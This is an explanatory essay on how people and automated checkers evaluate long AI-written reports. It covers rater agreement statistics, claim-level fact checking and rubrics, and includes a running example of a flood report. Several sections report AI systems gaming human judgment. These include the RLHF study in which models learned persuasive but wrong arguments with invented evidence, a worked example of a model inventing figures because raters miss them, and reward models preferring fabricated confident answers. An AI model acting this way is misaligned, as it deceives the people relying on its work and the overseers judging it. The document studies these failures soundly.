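Suppose the same raters pick the better draft in 100 pairs, and each chooses the first draft half the time. They would agree on 50% of the pairs by chance, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is read the same way but allows more than two raters. For numerical ratings, it can also treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

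The correction can be large in practice. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read research papers and recorded whether each one reported certain facts about its methods. On yes-or-no questions, the newly trained coders agreed with the lead researchers 81% of the time, but kappa was only 0.51, which implies that luck alone would have produced about 61%. These were questions about what a paper contains, with little room for taste, and the coders had trained for three weeks. (The test covered only five papers, so the figure is imprecise.)

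Kappa or alpha can be low even when raters are careful. If nearly every text deserves the same mark, raters would agree on most texts by chance, so a few stray marks will pull either value towards zero. Raters who share a bias also agree with each other, so a high value doesn't show that their marks are right.

### Crowdworkers and teachers

Much of the early evidence on raters comes from crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for small payments. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared them with English teachers. The study paired each of 200 story prompts from Reddit with one story by a person and one by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that often strayed from the prompt. It cut every story to at most 150 words, and three raters scored each one from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability.

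The human stories were plainly better, so a reliable group of raters should have scored them higher. The researchers had different crowdworkers rate the human stories on each of three days, then had another group rate the GPT-2 stories. The table shows how many points higher the human stories scored, on average, on the five-point scale.

| Raters | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|
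| Crowdworkers, one story at a time (range over three days) | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.31 |
| Crowdworkers, both stories side by side | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |

On some days, crowdworkers who saw one story at a time found almost no difference in relevance, but teachers who also saw one at a time did notice the difference. The crowdworkers did much better when they saw both stories, which supports the usual practice of asking raters to compare texts instead of scoring each one separately.

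Yet even the teachers often disagreed about individual stories. On the GPT-2 stories, their alpha was 0.54 for relevance but only 0.17 for coherence. They found coherence the hardest quality to judge because they kept trying to work out what the author had meant. Their alpha for grammar was 0.00, but this is a case where almost every text deserves the same high mark. Their average mark for grammar was 4.56 out of 5, and all three gave the same mark to about a quarter of the stories.

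Some of the noise in the crowdworkers' ratings came from workers who hadn't read the stories properly. At the average reading speed, 150 words take 38 seconds. Workers whose median time per story was under 40 seconds supplied about 42% of the ratings, and one prolific worker had a median of 13 seconds. The teachers took 70 seconds on average for a human story and 87 for a GPT-2 story. Karpinska and colleagues had already restricted most of these tasks to workers in English-speaking countries with good approval records, and stricter filters made little difference. A flat payment per item gives raters more reason to skim as the items get longer, though the researchers didn't test this.

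The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a consistent standard, which takes less than half an hour when the stories are short. A rater who needed the same number of flood reports would read for 10 to 21 hours before giving a dependable score.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, collects similar findings. One study it cites found that crowdworkers tend to judge a text by its form more than its content. Another found that they struggle to tell whether a text is useful or repeats itself, which are two of the main things the official would want to know about a flood report.

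These results are dated in that GPT-2's mistakes were easy to spot. Current models seldom lose track of a prompt within 150 words, so readers now have to find subtler faults. The stories were also all short, so the results are about who does the rating and how, and aren't direct evidence about length.

### Mistakes and matters of taste

Raters can disagree because one of them has made a mistake or because they want different things. An engineer makes a mistake by overlooking that the cost estimate in chapter 5 is for the wrong pumps. But two council members can both read the report correctly and still disagree, because one prefers a cheap embankment that will last 20 years and the other prefers an expensive wall that will last 80.

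Karpinska and colleagues tried to separate the two by having two of the teachers discuss 60 cases in which their scores had differed most. The researchers left out likability as too subjective. The teachers first rated the stories again without seeing their old scores. In about 20% of cases, one of them disagreed with their own earlier rating and attributed it to a lapse. In other cases, one teacher had missed a reference that the other recognised. They also differed over slang, which one marked down as ungrammatical and the other accepted because it suited the prompt. After discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories, and the remaining disagreements were due to differences in how strict they were.

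Much of the apparent difference of opinion was correctable. In the slang case, the teachers had read the word "grammar" in two reasonable ways, and a clearer instruction would have settled the disagreement. The teachers asked for a standard rubric. But discussion can also produce agreement because one person gives in without being persuaded, and an agreement rate alone doesn't show when this has happened.

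Adding more raters averages out random mistakes about which of two reports is better, but it doesn't resolve differences in what raters want. If half of them want full tables of pump capacities and the other half want two pages for the council, there is no single right answer. A reward model trained on their choices will learn some compromise, which may suit neither group. Jiang and colleagues' 25 judges often disagreed about open-ended responses, probably partly because of mistakes and partly because they wanted different things. A long report also involves more choices than an email about what to include and emphasise, so legitimate disagreement may well grow with length even if mistakes don't.

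### Whole summaries and single clauses

Krishna and colleagues come closer to the question of length, because they asked whether people agree more when they judge a text in small pieces. They used 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, each about 200 words long. In the coarse version, three annotators each gave the whole summary one score for how faithful it was to the source. In the fine version, three annotators decided for each clause-sized piece whether the source supported it, and the score was the share of supported pieces:

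faithfulness = number of supported pieces / total number of pieces

When annotators scored whole summaries of the stories on a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators was 18.5 points. When they judged individual clauses instead, it fell to 6.8. For biomedical articles it fell from 11.8 to 7.3, or from 11.7 to 9.3 for summaries by models that the researchers had prevented from copying long phrases. Both methods ranked the models in the same order on average, so the whole-summary scores were noisier but did not obviously favor different models.

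Part of this improvement comes from averaging. If an annotator slips at random on 10% of the pieces in a 20-piece summary, the score typically moves by about 7 points from one attempt to the next. If the annotator slips equally often over the flood report's 1,500 pieces, the score moves by less than 1 point. For this kind of score, a longer document makes the result more stable, contrary to the third premise. This stability requires 17 hours of checking per report, although a random sample of pieces would be enough for many purposes. When Krishna and colleagues used only half of the pieces, the ranking of summaries stayed close to the full ranking, but variation between annotators rose by 30 to 40%.

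The stable score, though, is an average that counts every claim equally. A report that gives the wrong height for the east wall and gets 1,499 trivial details right would score 99.9%. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that their findings may not carry over to coherence or to the choice of what to include. A reader can judge those qualities only by looking at more than one clause.

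In a separate test, researchers planted errors in the text, and annotators judged 93% of pieces correctly. Suppose a reader had that accuracy for both true and false pieces, and 1% of the flood report's 1,500 pieces were false. The reader would catch 14 of the 15 false ones but also flag about 104 true ones, and would have to recheck all 118 to tell them apart. Real errors may be harder to find than the planted ones, which were mostly wrong names or reversed statements.

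### Full-length reports and professional work

Newer studies have used much longer texts. In *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 640 research reports that four commercial systems wrote in answer to 40 questions, mostly in Chinese. The median report was about 9,610 tokens long. Two annotators independently scored each report from 0 to 10 for readability, which covered structure, presentation and any one-sidedness in the argument. A third joined when their scores differed by a lot.

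They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between reports and how much reflects the annotators. For the average of two annotators it was 0.76, which they describe as high. A standard formula gives the equivalent for one annotator:

reliability of one = reliability of the average / (2 − reliability of the average) = 0.76 / 1.24 ≈ 0.61

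By the same reasoning, four annotators would reach about 0.86. This is respectable for documents about half as long as the flood report, and it is evidence against the idea that people can't judge long texts consistently. But agreement was easier to reach in this study because the researchers wrote some prompts to produce worse reports, and raters agree more when quality varies widely. The raters were also judging readability, which is easier to judge than whether a report is right.

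To save money, Chen and colleagues had a model look up evidence and propose scores for comprehensiveness, insight and following instructions. People then reviewed the scores and corrected them where necessary. This was sensible, but people who see a proposed score first may stay close to it. The study therefore doesn't independently measure how well human readers agree on these qualities, which take the most work to judge.

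*GDPval* measured how closely expert graders agreed on overall quality. Each grader's score was 1 if they preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if they preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two graders was 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 71%. It would average 50% if graders tossed a coin between the two deliverables, and 56% if they chose at random among all three verdicts, so the experts' agreement was above chance by a clear but modest margin.

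If one deliverable in each pair is better, there are no ties, and graders make mistakes independently, 71% agreement means each grader is right about 82% of the time. The majority of three graders would be right about 92% of the time. Those assumptions are generous, because some of the disagreement is surely about taste. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-rate deliverables for which GPT-5 had lost, the experts judged GPT-5's version better in 23% of the new ratings.

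Agreement was also lower for stronger models, since their work was harder to tell apart from an expert's. For a developer this may be the more serious problem, because raters' judgments become noisier as models improve, even when the texts are short.

None of these studies gave the same raters short and long versions of comparable work and measured the change in agreement. The evidence that length itself makes judgments noisier is therefore indirect. It consists of the gap between whole-text and clause-by-clause scores and the difficulty of holding 15,000 words in mind.

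### What published studies report

Mei and colleagues show why it would be difficult to test the third premise by collecting many published evaluations and checking whether agreement falls as texts get longer. They screened 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025, and a keyword search left 8,408. Three language models then voted on those and identified 3,620 papers about free-form text generation, of which 1,891 appeared to include human evaluation. The researchers sampled 356 of these, all from 2024 and 2025, found that 284 qualified, and coded those by hand. "Long-form" in their study means any free-form writing, including dialogue, so many of the texts were far shorter than 2,000 words.

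Mei and colleagues checked each paper against 20 criteria covering what raters judged, how the researchers collected the judgments, and how they analysed them. A paper got credit for giving any information on a criterion, however little. Mei and colleagues expected most studies to meet 15 or 16 criteria, since some don't apply to every study. The median was 7, and only five papers met more than 13.

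Nearly all papers (98%) named the qualities they evaluated, and 85% gave the number of texts. But only about half included the guidelines raters followed, or justified their choice of qualities. Without the guidelines, a reader can't know whether "coherence" meant that the sentences fit together or that the argument held up. Of the papers with more than one rater, about half reported how much the raters agreed. Only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals, and no paper calculated in advance how many judgments it would need. The typical study had three raters and about 170 texts.

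Meanwhile, a growing share of papers on free-form writing do without human evaluation. The counts for the annual ACL conference, one of the two largest of these meetings, are:

| ACL conference | Papers on free-form generation | With human evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 289 | 192 | 66% |
| 2024 | 275 | 177 | 64% |
| 2025 | 806 | 351 | 44% |

The percentages are approximate because the counts come from the models' votes, which were wrong on about a fifth of the papers that the researchers checked by hand. The number of papers with human evaluation nearly doubled in the same period and stayed at about a fifth of all papers at the conference. The number of papers about generation grew faster, as researchers took on far more work than they had raters for.

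Half of the hand-coded papers used model judges, and some used them to judge qualities that no person had assessed. Zeinali and colleagues, for instance, reused the *GDPval* tasks but replaced the expert graders with a model, whose verdicts matched human experts' on 23 of 32 comparisons.

### Experts with time and tools

One could reasonably object that the third premise describes bad raters. Crowdworkers who spend 13 seconds on a story are weak evidence of how well engineers review a report when they spend a morning on it. Trained people with clear instructions do much better: the teachers picked out the human stories, annotators caught most planted errors, and pairs of readers gave fairly consistent scores to reports of nearly 10,000 tokens. Expertise needn't cost much more, either. Karpinska and colleagues paid $144 for crowdworkers to rate 200 stories and $187.50 for teachers, or $262.50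 for teachers hired through a freelance website.

The objection is largely right about reliability, but cost remains a problem. If three experts reviewed each of 10,000 comparisons, and each *GDPval*-style review took 109 minutes, the work would take about 54,500 hours and cost about $2.6 million at median wages. Experienced professionals usually earn more. A large developer could afford this once for an important model, though a university group probably couldn't, and even the developer couldn't repeat it every few weeks as the model changed.

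Tools have helped less than hoped. Krishna and colleagues highlighted the source passages relevant to each clause. This sped up the first few judgments but barely changed accuracy or time over the whole task, even when the researchers had chosen the passages by hand. Most annotators said they still had to read the entire source, and they often relied on keyword search.

The official in the river town reviews the report alone, perhaps in an afternoon, with no second reader to catch what the official misses. A developer can pay many readers and average their judgments, but the person who has to act on the report usually can't.

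## How readers come to approve flawed text

Bias in readers' judgments does more damage to training than noise, which only slows it down. If most readers skim past an invented pump capacity, a model trained on their judgments learns that it can invent such figures without penalty, and more training on such judgments makes the problem worse.

### What the reward favours

Suppose raters notice awkward prose every time but miss 40% of false claims, and they take off one point for each fault they notice. The model is writing about a pumping station whose capacity isn't in any of its sources. It can write a clumsy but honest sentence explaining that the figure is missing, or a smooth sentence with an invented figure:

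expected penalty for the clumsy, honest sentence = 1.0 × 1 point = 1.0

expected penalty for the smooth, invented figure = 0.6 × 1 point = 0.6

Inventing the figure scores 0.4 points better on average, so training makes it more likely. Averaging scores from a hundred raters wouldn't help, because the average penalty would settle closer to 0.6. Pooling the errors they find could help. If raters miss errors independently, three of them will all miss the same false claim only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But if they all miss the claims that only an engineer would question, pooling won't help.

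The developer could also tell raters to take off two points for a false claim. The invention then loses 1.2 points on average, which is more than the honest sentence loses. But the 40% of false claims that raters miss isn't a fixed share. Suppose half of the model's false claims are crude ones that raters catch 90% of the time, and the other half are plausible ones that they catch 30% of the time. Raters still catch 60% overall, but a crude falsehood loses 1.8 points on average and a plausible one loses 0.6. Training removes the crude ones and keeps the plausible ones, which still lose less than the honest sentence. Raters now miss 70% of the false claims they see, though they are as careful as before.

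A sentence that is both true and graceful loses no points, so if the model could write one, inventing something would not raise its score. Raters' failure to notice invented claims therefore does the most damage where the truth is hard to find or hard to express well.

### Evaluators before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They had people judge the work of two small models, with about 7 billion parameters each, before and after RLHF. The work covered two tasks with known right answers, so the researchers could tell when the people were wrong.

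In one task, the model chose between two answers to a reading-comprehension question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions. One was task-specific, trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions. The other was general, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users send a request to two models and pick the better reply. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for those, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who in a pilot had checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own.

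Thirty-five people from a freelance website, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated the answers. They could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Each task used 250 problems, and no evaluator knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

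| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they weren't putting in less effort.

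Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had visible flaws, such as defending one answer and then drifting to the other. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One argument about open-access journals cited made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator gave as a reason for agreeing. The model's programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

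Wen and colleagues also trained models with correct answers as the reward, and had people judge the results on 160 of the problems. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes fooled people far less often. On the questions, people were fooled less often partly because the reward did not favour good explanations, so the explanations were unconvincing and left many evaluators unsure.

### A dispute over the experiment

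Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). During training, the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of its length. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened passages. The reward models scored each argument without access to any of the passage. The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't recognise it, so training could reward little more than arguments that sounded right.

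Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward, using a newer model that could reason before answering and giving both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original setup had left it at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. The original training had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they doubt that this explains most of the programming result.

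Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that people with little time can't check a long source either. The first point is weak, since a developer who noticed that most questions had become unanswerable would fix it. The second is better, because a reward model that never receives the passage is an extreme case of an evaluator with no time to read it. At the average reading speed, a 5,000-token passage takes about 16 minutes, and the evaluators had three.

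The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when the model can't find the truth and the reader can't check, as with the missing pump capacity, and poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. With good sources, the model can avoid this situation in most of the flood report. Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger and add that models in real products have already learned to mislead people through training on user feedback.

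### Dead links

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons for an early assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with it and, at each step, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful, but they still often preferred replies with broken web links.

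The workers could have identified a dead link by clicking it, but Bai and colleagues hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking. A reply with links looks well researched whether or not the links work.

The reward models trained on these choices had a similar weakness. In one test, a person asks how US presidential elections work, and the reply is either an apology for not knowing or a fluent account supposedly based on a web search. The fluent account says there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270. The reward model strongly preferred this account, although the apology would at least have sent the person elsewhere for the answer. People had written this example, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the reward model was more prone to such mistakes because it had trained only on text by models.

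The dead links pose a problem for the argument for dialogue, because its fifth premise is that a person can judge and correct short turns. These crowdworkers judged one turn at a time, and often didn't check the text even though there was very little of it.

### Length and formatting

Readers can see a reply's length and headings before they read it. According to *compar:IA* (2026), some people on the French government's site for comparing models may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both replies carefully. The paper also lists a bias towards the opening, in which the early part of a reply influences the vote too much. If that holds for long documents, a good executive summary could lead readers to approve a weak flood report. The paper lists both problems as risks and does not measure how often they occur.

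The simplest way to measure a preference for length is to compare the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) did this with answers to clinical cases and found that the preferred ones were systematically longer. Answers with higher preference scores also tended to do worse on the criteria that matter most for safety. But readers may also prefer longer answers because they contain more. A flood report that covers all nine of a town's pumping stations will be longer than one that covers only six, and readers should prefer it.

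A length-controlled comparison tries to separate the two by adding a term to the formula that turns scores into preferences. As before, a and b are the scores of outputs A and B, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A:

log odds that A wins = (a − b) + γ × (length of A − length of B)

The analyst estimates γ, the effect of length, from many comparisons among many models, then calculates which model would win if the lengths were equal. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a log odds of about 0.41. A's replies are 200 words longer, and γ is 0.3 per 100 words. Length then accounts for 0.6, which leaves a − b at about −0.19. At equal length, A would win only about 45% of the time. Further terms can correct for headings, bullet points or bold type in the same way.

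The correction treats everything associated with length as bias, so the report with nine pumping stations would lose some of the credit it deserves for the extra three.

The largest recent collection of human judgments on longer answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), gives less support to the idea that people simply like length. It contains 1.3 million comparisons of answers to questions that need an explanation. Jahan et al. used automatic tools to score about 5,000 of the pairs on nine qualities, then fitted a model to predict which answer people preferred. Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41). Conciseness also had a positive weight (0.17), which would be unlikely if people preferred padding.

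Factual accuracy had a weight of only 0.05. The tools use different scales and some are more accurate than others, so the weights aren't strictly comparable. The complete model also predicted only 68% of the preferences correctly. Still, one would expect this pattern from readers who can see that an answer is well organised and seems to cover everything but don't look up its claims.

Jahan and colleagues' collection is new, but its judgments come from datasets published in 2022 and 2023, mostly from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. They find that GPT-4o favours longer answers more than the human judges did, which matters wherever a model replaces a human judge. There is little recent evidence on whether people judging current models still favour length for its own sake.

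A model can exploit readers' preference for longer answers, whatever the reason for it. Wen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a model trained on a reward learned from Stack Exchange votes began writing long answers of lower quality.

Another approach is to decide in advance which text should be better. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality by varying its instructions. When practising attorneys compared the documents, they preferred the one meant to be better about 67% of the time. In some of the other cases, they may have reasonably disagreed with the intended order. But these were experienced lawyers judging a familiar kind of work, and a reward model trained on their choices would also learn from the ones that went against that order.

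### Invented references in a government report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the rules and software it uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The 237-page report cost 440,000 Australian dollars, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). It cited academic works that don't exist and included a made-up quote from a federal court judgment.

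The department (DEWR) had done a limited check of the references before delivery. Emails it released under freedom of information law include a list of "formatting issues" from 1 July 2025. Nine of the twelve items are broken links, affecting eleven footnotes, and the other three concern page numbers. Deloitte delivered the final report three days later.

The department later checked each reference and found that all eleven of those footnotes cited real sources. Several links had broken only because of a stray space in the address. The invented works had no links to test. One of them, a book about Australia's welfare agency credited to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, appeared in six footnotes with a publisher and page numbers.

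Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the faults. According to The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI*, he noticed that the report cited colleagues' books to support conclusions inconsistent with their work, and contacted the Australian Financial Review. The newspaper put questions to the department on 22 August, seven weeks after the report was delivered.

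Deloitte assured the department the same day that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the newspaper asked about the court case, having found that the judge's orders contained neither the quotation nor the paragraphs cited for it, 25 and 26. Deloitte eventually also rewrote its summary of the case, which was in the body of the report.

In September, according to letters that DEWR also released, Deloitte acknowledged using generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. It acknowledged that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte stood by its findings and recommendations throughout.

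The Deloitte case shows how faults can get past two organisations that both had reason to look for them. It doesn't show how well models write whole reports, since Deloitte described using AI only for particular tasks. Nobody knows how many similar reports remain undiscovered.

### Readers with something at stake

One objection is that paid raters are the wrong people to worry about, because readers who will live with the consequences of an error should check more carefully. A crowdworker loses nothing by approving a false pump capacity, but the official may have to explain to flooded residents why the pumps were too small.

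The evidence partly supports this. Rudge knew the field and the people whose work the report misused, and seems to have needed no instructions or payment to read it closely. The department checked well over a hundred references individually once its own credibility was at risk, down to misspelled names and wrong publication years. The crowdworkers who skimmed the stories they were rating had no comparable reason to read carefully.

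But the department also had a stake in the report's accuracy before publication. It had paid for the report, intended to rely on it and was about to put its name to it, yet the errors it corrected were in the page numbers. Deloitte's reputation was at stake, but its first review after the newspaper's enquiry still missed the invented quotation.

Paying evaluators to be accurate doesn't seem to be enough either. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for each correct verdict on an answer and $1.50 for each wrong one. For programs, a confident correct verdict earned $9 and a confident wrong one $1. The researchers had dropped careless applicants during a practice round. The remaining evaluators were still fooled, though they had only three minutes, which left little time to check. If Chandna and colleagues are right that user feedback has taught models in real products to mislead people, some of that feedback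 came from people asking for themselves.

Readers with a stake in a document have a reason to check it, but they may still lack the time, or the knowledge to see which sentence looks wrong. Rudge had that knowledge, but the department's staff apparently didn't until someone told them where to look. The official with the flood report would probably gain more by sending the chapter on pumps to the engineer who runs them than by rereading it.

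## Judging documents in parts and with model judges

According to premise 2 of the argument for dialogue, the signal about which open-ended document is better comes from readers. But a developer doesn't have to pay someone to read every draft in full. A program can check the draft's claims one at a time, or a language model can either mark the draft against a rubric or read all of it and give a verdict. Researchers have compared all three methods with human readers, and the results depend heavily on the task.

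### Checking one claim at a time

The best-known claim checker, FActScore (2023), splits a long text into "atomic facts", each a single piece of information, and checks each one against a knowledge source, as *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) describes. SAFE (2024) used search to check claims. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), SAFE extended the method beyond biographies and added steps to clarify vague references and discard irrelevant claims. Critics found that the relevance filter also discarded many claims worth checking, and built VeriScore, which doesn't assume that every claim is verifiable.

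Suppose the flood report contains this paragraph:

> The east wall dates from 1968, is 2.4 metres high and protects about 900 homes. The council inspected it in March and found no cracks. The council should raise it by half a metre before replacing the Mill Lane pumps, which engineers describe as reliable and which can move 300 litres a second.

A model would split it into claims like these:

1. The east wall dates from 1968.
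2. The east wall is 2.4 metres high.
3. The east wall protects about 900 homes.
4. The council inspected the east wall in March.
5. The inspection found no cracks in the east wall.
6. Engineers describe the Mill Lane pumps as reliable.
7. The Mill Lane pumps can move 300 litres a second.

Claim 4 replaces the paragraph's "it" with "the east wall" because the checker will look at the claim by itself. Claim 6 is about what engineers say, so it can be true even if the pumps are bad. The instructions for the checker *TriQua* (2026) treat all reported opinions this way. The recommendation to raise the wall doesn't produce a claim because no document could confirm it.

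A model then searches the council's records for evidence on each claim. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses three labels: supported, contradicted and not supported. Say the records put the number of homes at 600 and don't mention the pumps' capacity. Claim 3 is contradicted, claim 7 is not supported, and the other five are supported:

precision = supported claims / all claims = 5 / 7 ≈ 71%

This is essentially the faithfulness score that Krishna and colleagues' annotators produced by hand. At their pace, a person would need 17 hours to check the whole flood report, whereas a model can check many claims at once. The result also shows where the faults are, which a single score for the report doesn't.

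### Marking faulty passages

In span annotation, the annotator highlights each faulty stretch of text and gives it a category, such as "contradicts the source". This can also catch faults that aren't false claims, such as a clumsy translation or a bad argument. In *Large Language Models as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had six models annotate text this way and give a one-sentence reason for each mark.

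Agreement between two annotators is hard to measure because they may highlight different amounts of text for the same error. Kasner and colleagues give partial credit for overlap. If a person highlights "900" and the model highlights "about 900 homes", the overlap covers all of the person's highlight but only 3 of the model's 15 characters. The F1 score combines these two fractions, 1 and 0.2, as 2 × 1 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2), or about 0.33, even though both found the same error.

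On this kind of measure, the models agreed moderately well with skilled annotators, and in some settings about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The researchers also checked a sample of marks by hand and judged 49.5% of the models' marks completely correct, or 56.5% for models that reason before answering, which is similar to the figure for carefully selected crowdworkers. The rest were wrong in some way, such as in their category or their reason. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the texts were short. The weather forecasts, product descriptions and football reports averaged 118 words, and the news articles, which were the longest texts, averaged 914.

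### What claim checks miss

The simplest way to improve the flood paragraph's precision is to delete claims 3 and 7. It then scores 100% and tells the council less. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, point out that factuality checks can't penalise a text for what it leaves out. *Beyond Precision* therefore adds a second measure:

recall = reference facts that the text covers / all reference facts

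If an engineer lists ten things the council should know about the wall and the pumps, and the paragraph covers four, recall is 40%. Such a list is hard to get. *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (Ju, Verberne and colleagues, 2025) derived its lists from human-written summaries of sets of news articles. A model turned each summary into questions and then judged how many of them a new text answered. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote without source passages, its texts answered 27% of the questions on one dataset and 21% on the other. When it was given passages that together answered every question, its texts still answered only 65% and 62%.

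A claim checker can also miss contradictions between chapters, because it compares each claim with outside sources and not with the report's other claims. If chapter 2 takes the height of the east wall from a 2009 survey and chapter 6 takes a different height from a 2023 survey, both claims may pass. Comparing every claim with every other would mean checking 1,124,250 pairs for a report with 1,500 claims, though a program could reduce this by grouping claims about the same wall or pump. The program would still miss conflicting recommendations about the wall unless it extracted those too.

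True claims can also mislead in combination. Suppose the river flooded the east quarter and the council then raised the wall. A report that mentions the wall before the flood suggests that the higher wall failed. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested whether evaluators notice this in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, using 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They had a model reorder the events in each summary to imply different causes. They then measured how often an evaluator scored the accurate summary higher than the misleading one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

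FActScore, which splits a summary into separate facts, got 50.5% with GPT-4o-mini. The same small model got 64.2% when it read the whole summary and gave one score, so splitting the text removed information that the evaluator needed. Newer models would probably do better at reading the whole summary, but a better model can't recover the order of events from a list of separate facts. Zheng and colleagues' method checks the order as well as the facts, and it beat the existing claim checkers by more than 8 points.

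### Rubrics that experts write

A rubric can include things that claim checks miss, because its author decides what a good report should contain. The annotators behind *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks from everyday life and work, wrote 4,014 pass-or-fail items, about 20 per task. For each item they recorded whether it was objective or a matter of judgment, whether it was explicit or implied in the request, whether it was a must-have, and its weight. About 40% of the items refer to a particular number, event or document, so a judge can look for something definite.

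Another benchmark, ResearchRubrics, has 2,593 expert-written criteria for 101 requests, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). Some criteria describe faults and carry negative weights. *Dr.Credit* (2026) explains that the score is the weighted share of criteria met, as in Gunjal and colleagues' rubric rewards, except that faults subtract from the points earned without lowering the maximum possible.

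Suppose the flood rubric gives 5 points for listing every pumping station, 5 for costing every option, 3 for saying where water would get in first, and −4 for relying on the survey that the council withdrew. A report that lists the stations and says where water would get in first, but doesn't cost every option and relies on the withdrawn survey, scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 13, or about 0.31. Without relying on that survey, it would score about 0.62. A developer who used this score as a training reward would be treating relying on the survey as slightly less serious than leaving out all the pumping stations, and an engineer might well disagree.

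Writing rubrics is slow, even with the help of software. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* also describes DeepResearch Bench II, for which software extracted 9,430 criteria from expert-written articles. Experts then spent more than 400 hours reviewing the criteria, or about two and a half minutes on each.

Applying the criteria is easier to automate, because a model can fairly reliably tell whether a report mentions a given fact. Huang and colleagues compared 3,695 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments about whether a report met a criterion with human-reviewed labels. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.89 for pass-or-fail judgments and 0.81 when "partially satisfied" was also an option.

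Combining thousands of these small judgments into a judgment of the report is harder. Huang and colleagues' pipeline used Wikipedia links to generate 44,102 criteria for 144 research requests, about 306 per request. Three experts rated 72 reports, and the share of criteria met had a rank correlation of 0.60 with their overall ratings. A more elaborate score, which separately measures how many directions a report explores and how far it follows them, had a correlation of 0.83. The best of 16 research agents, Claude Opus 5, scored 57% on this measure. A model chose the criteria, and a sensible writer would leave some of them out, so this score doesn't mean the agent's reports were missing 43% of what a reader needs.

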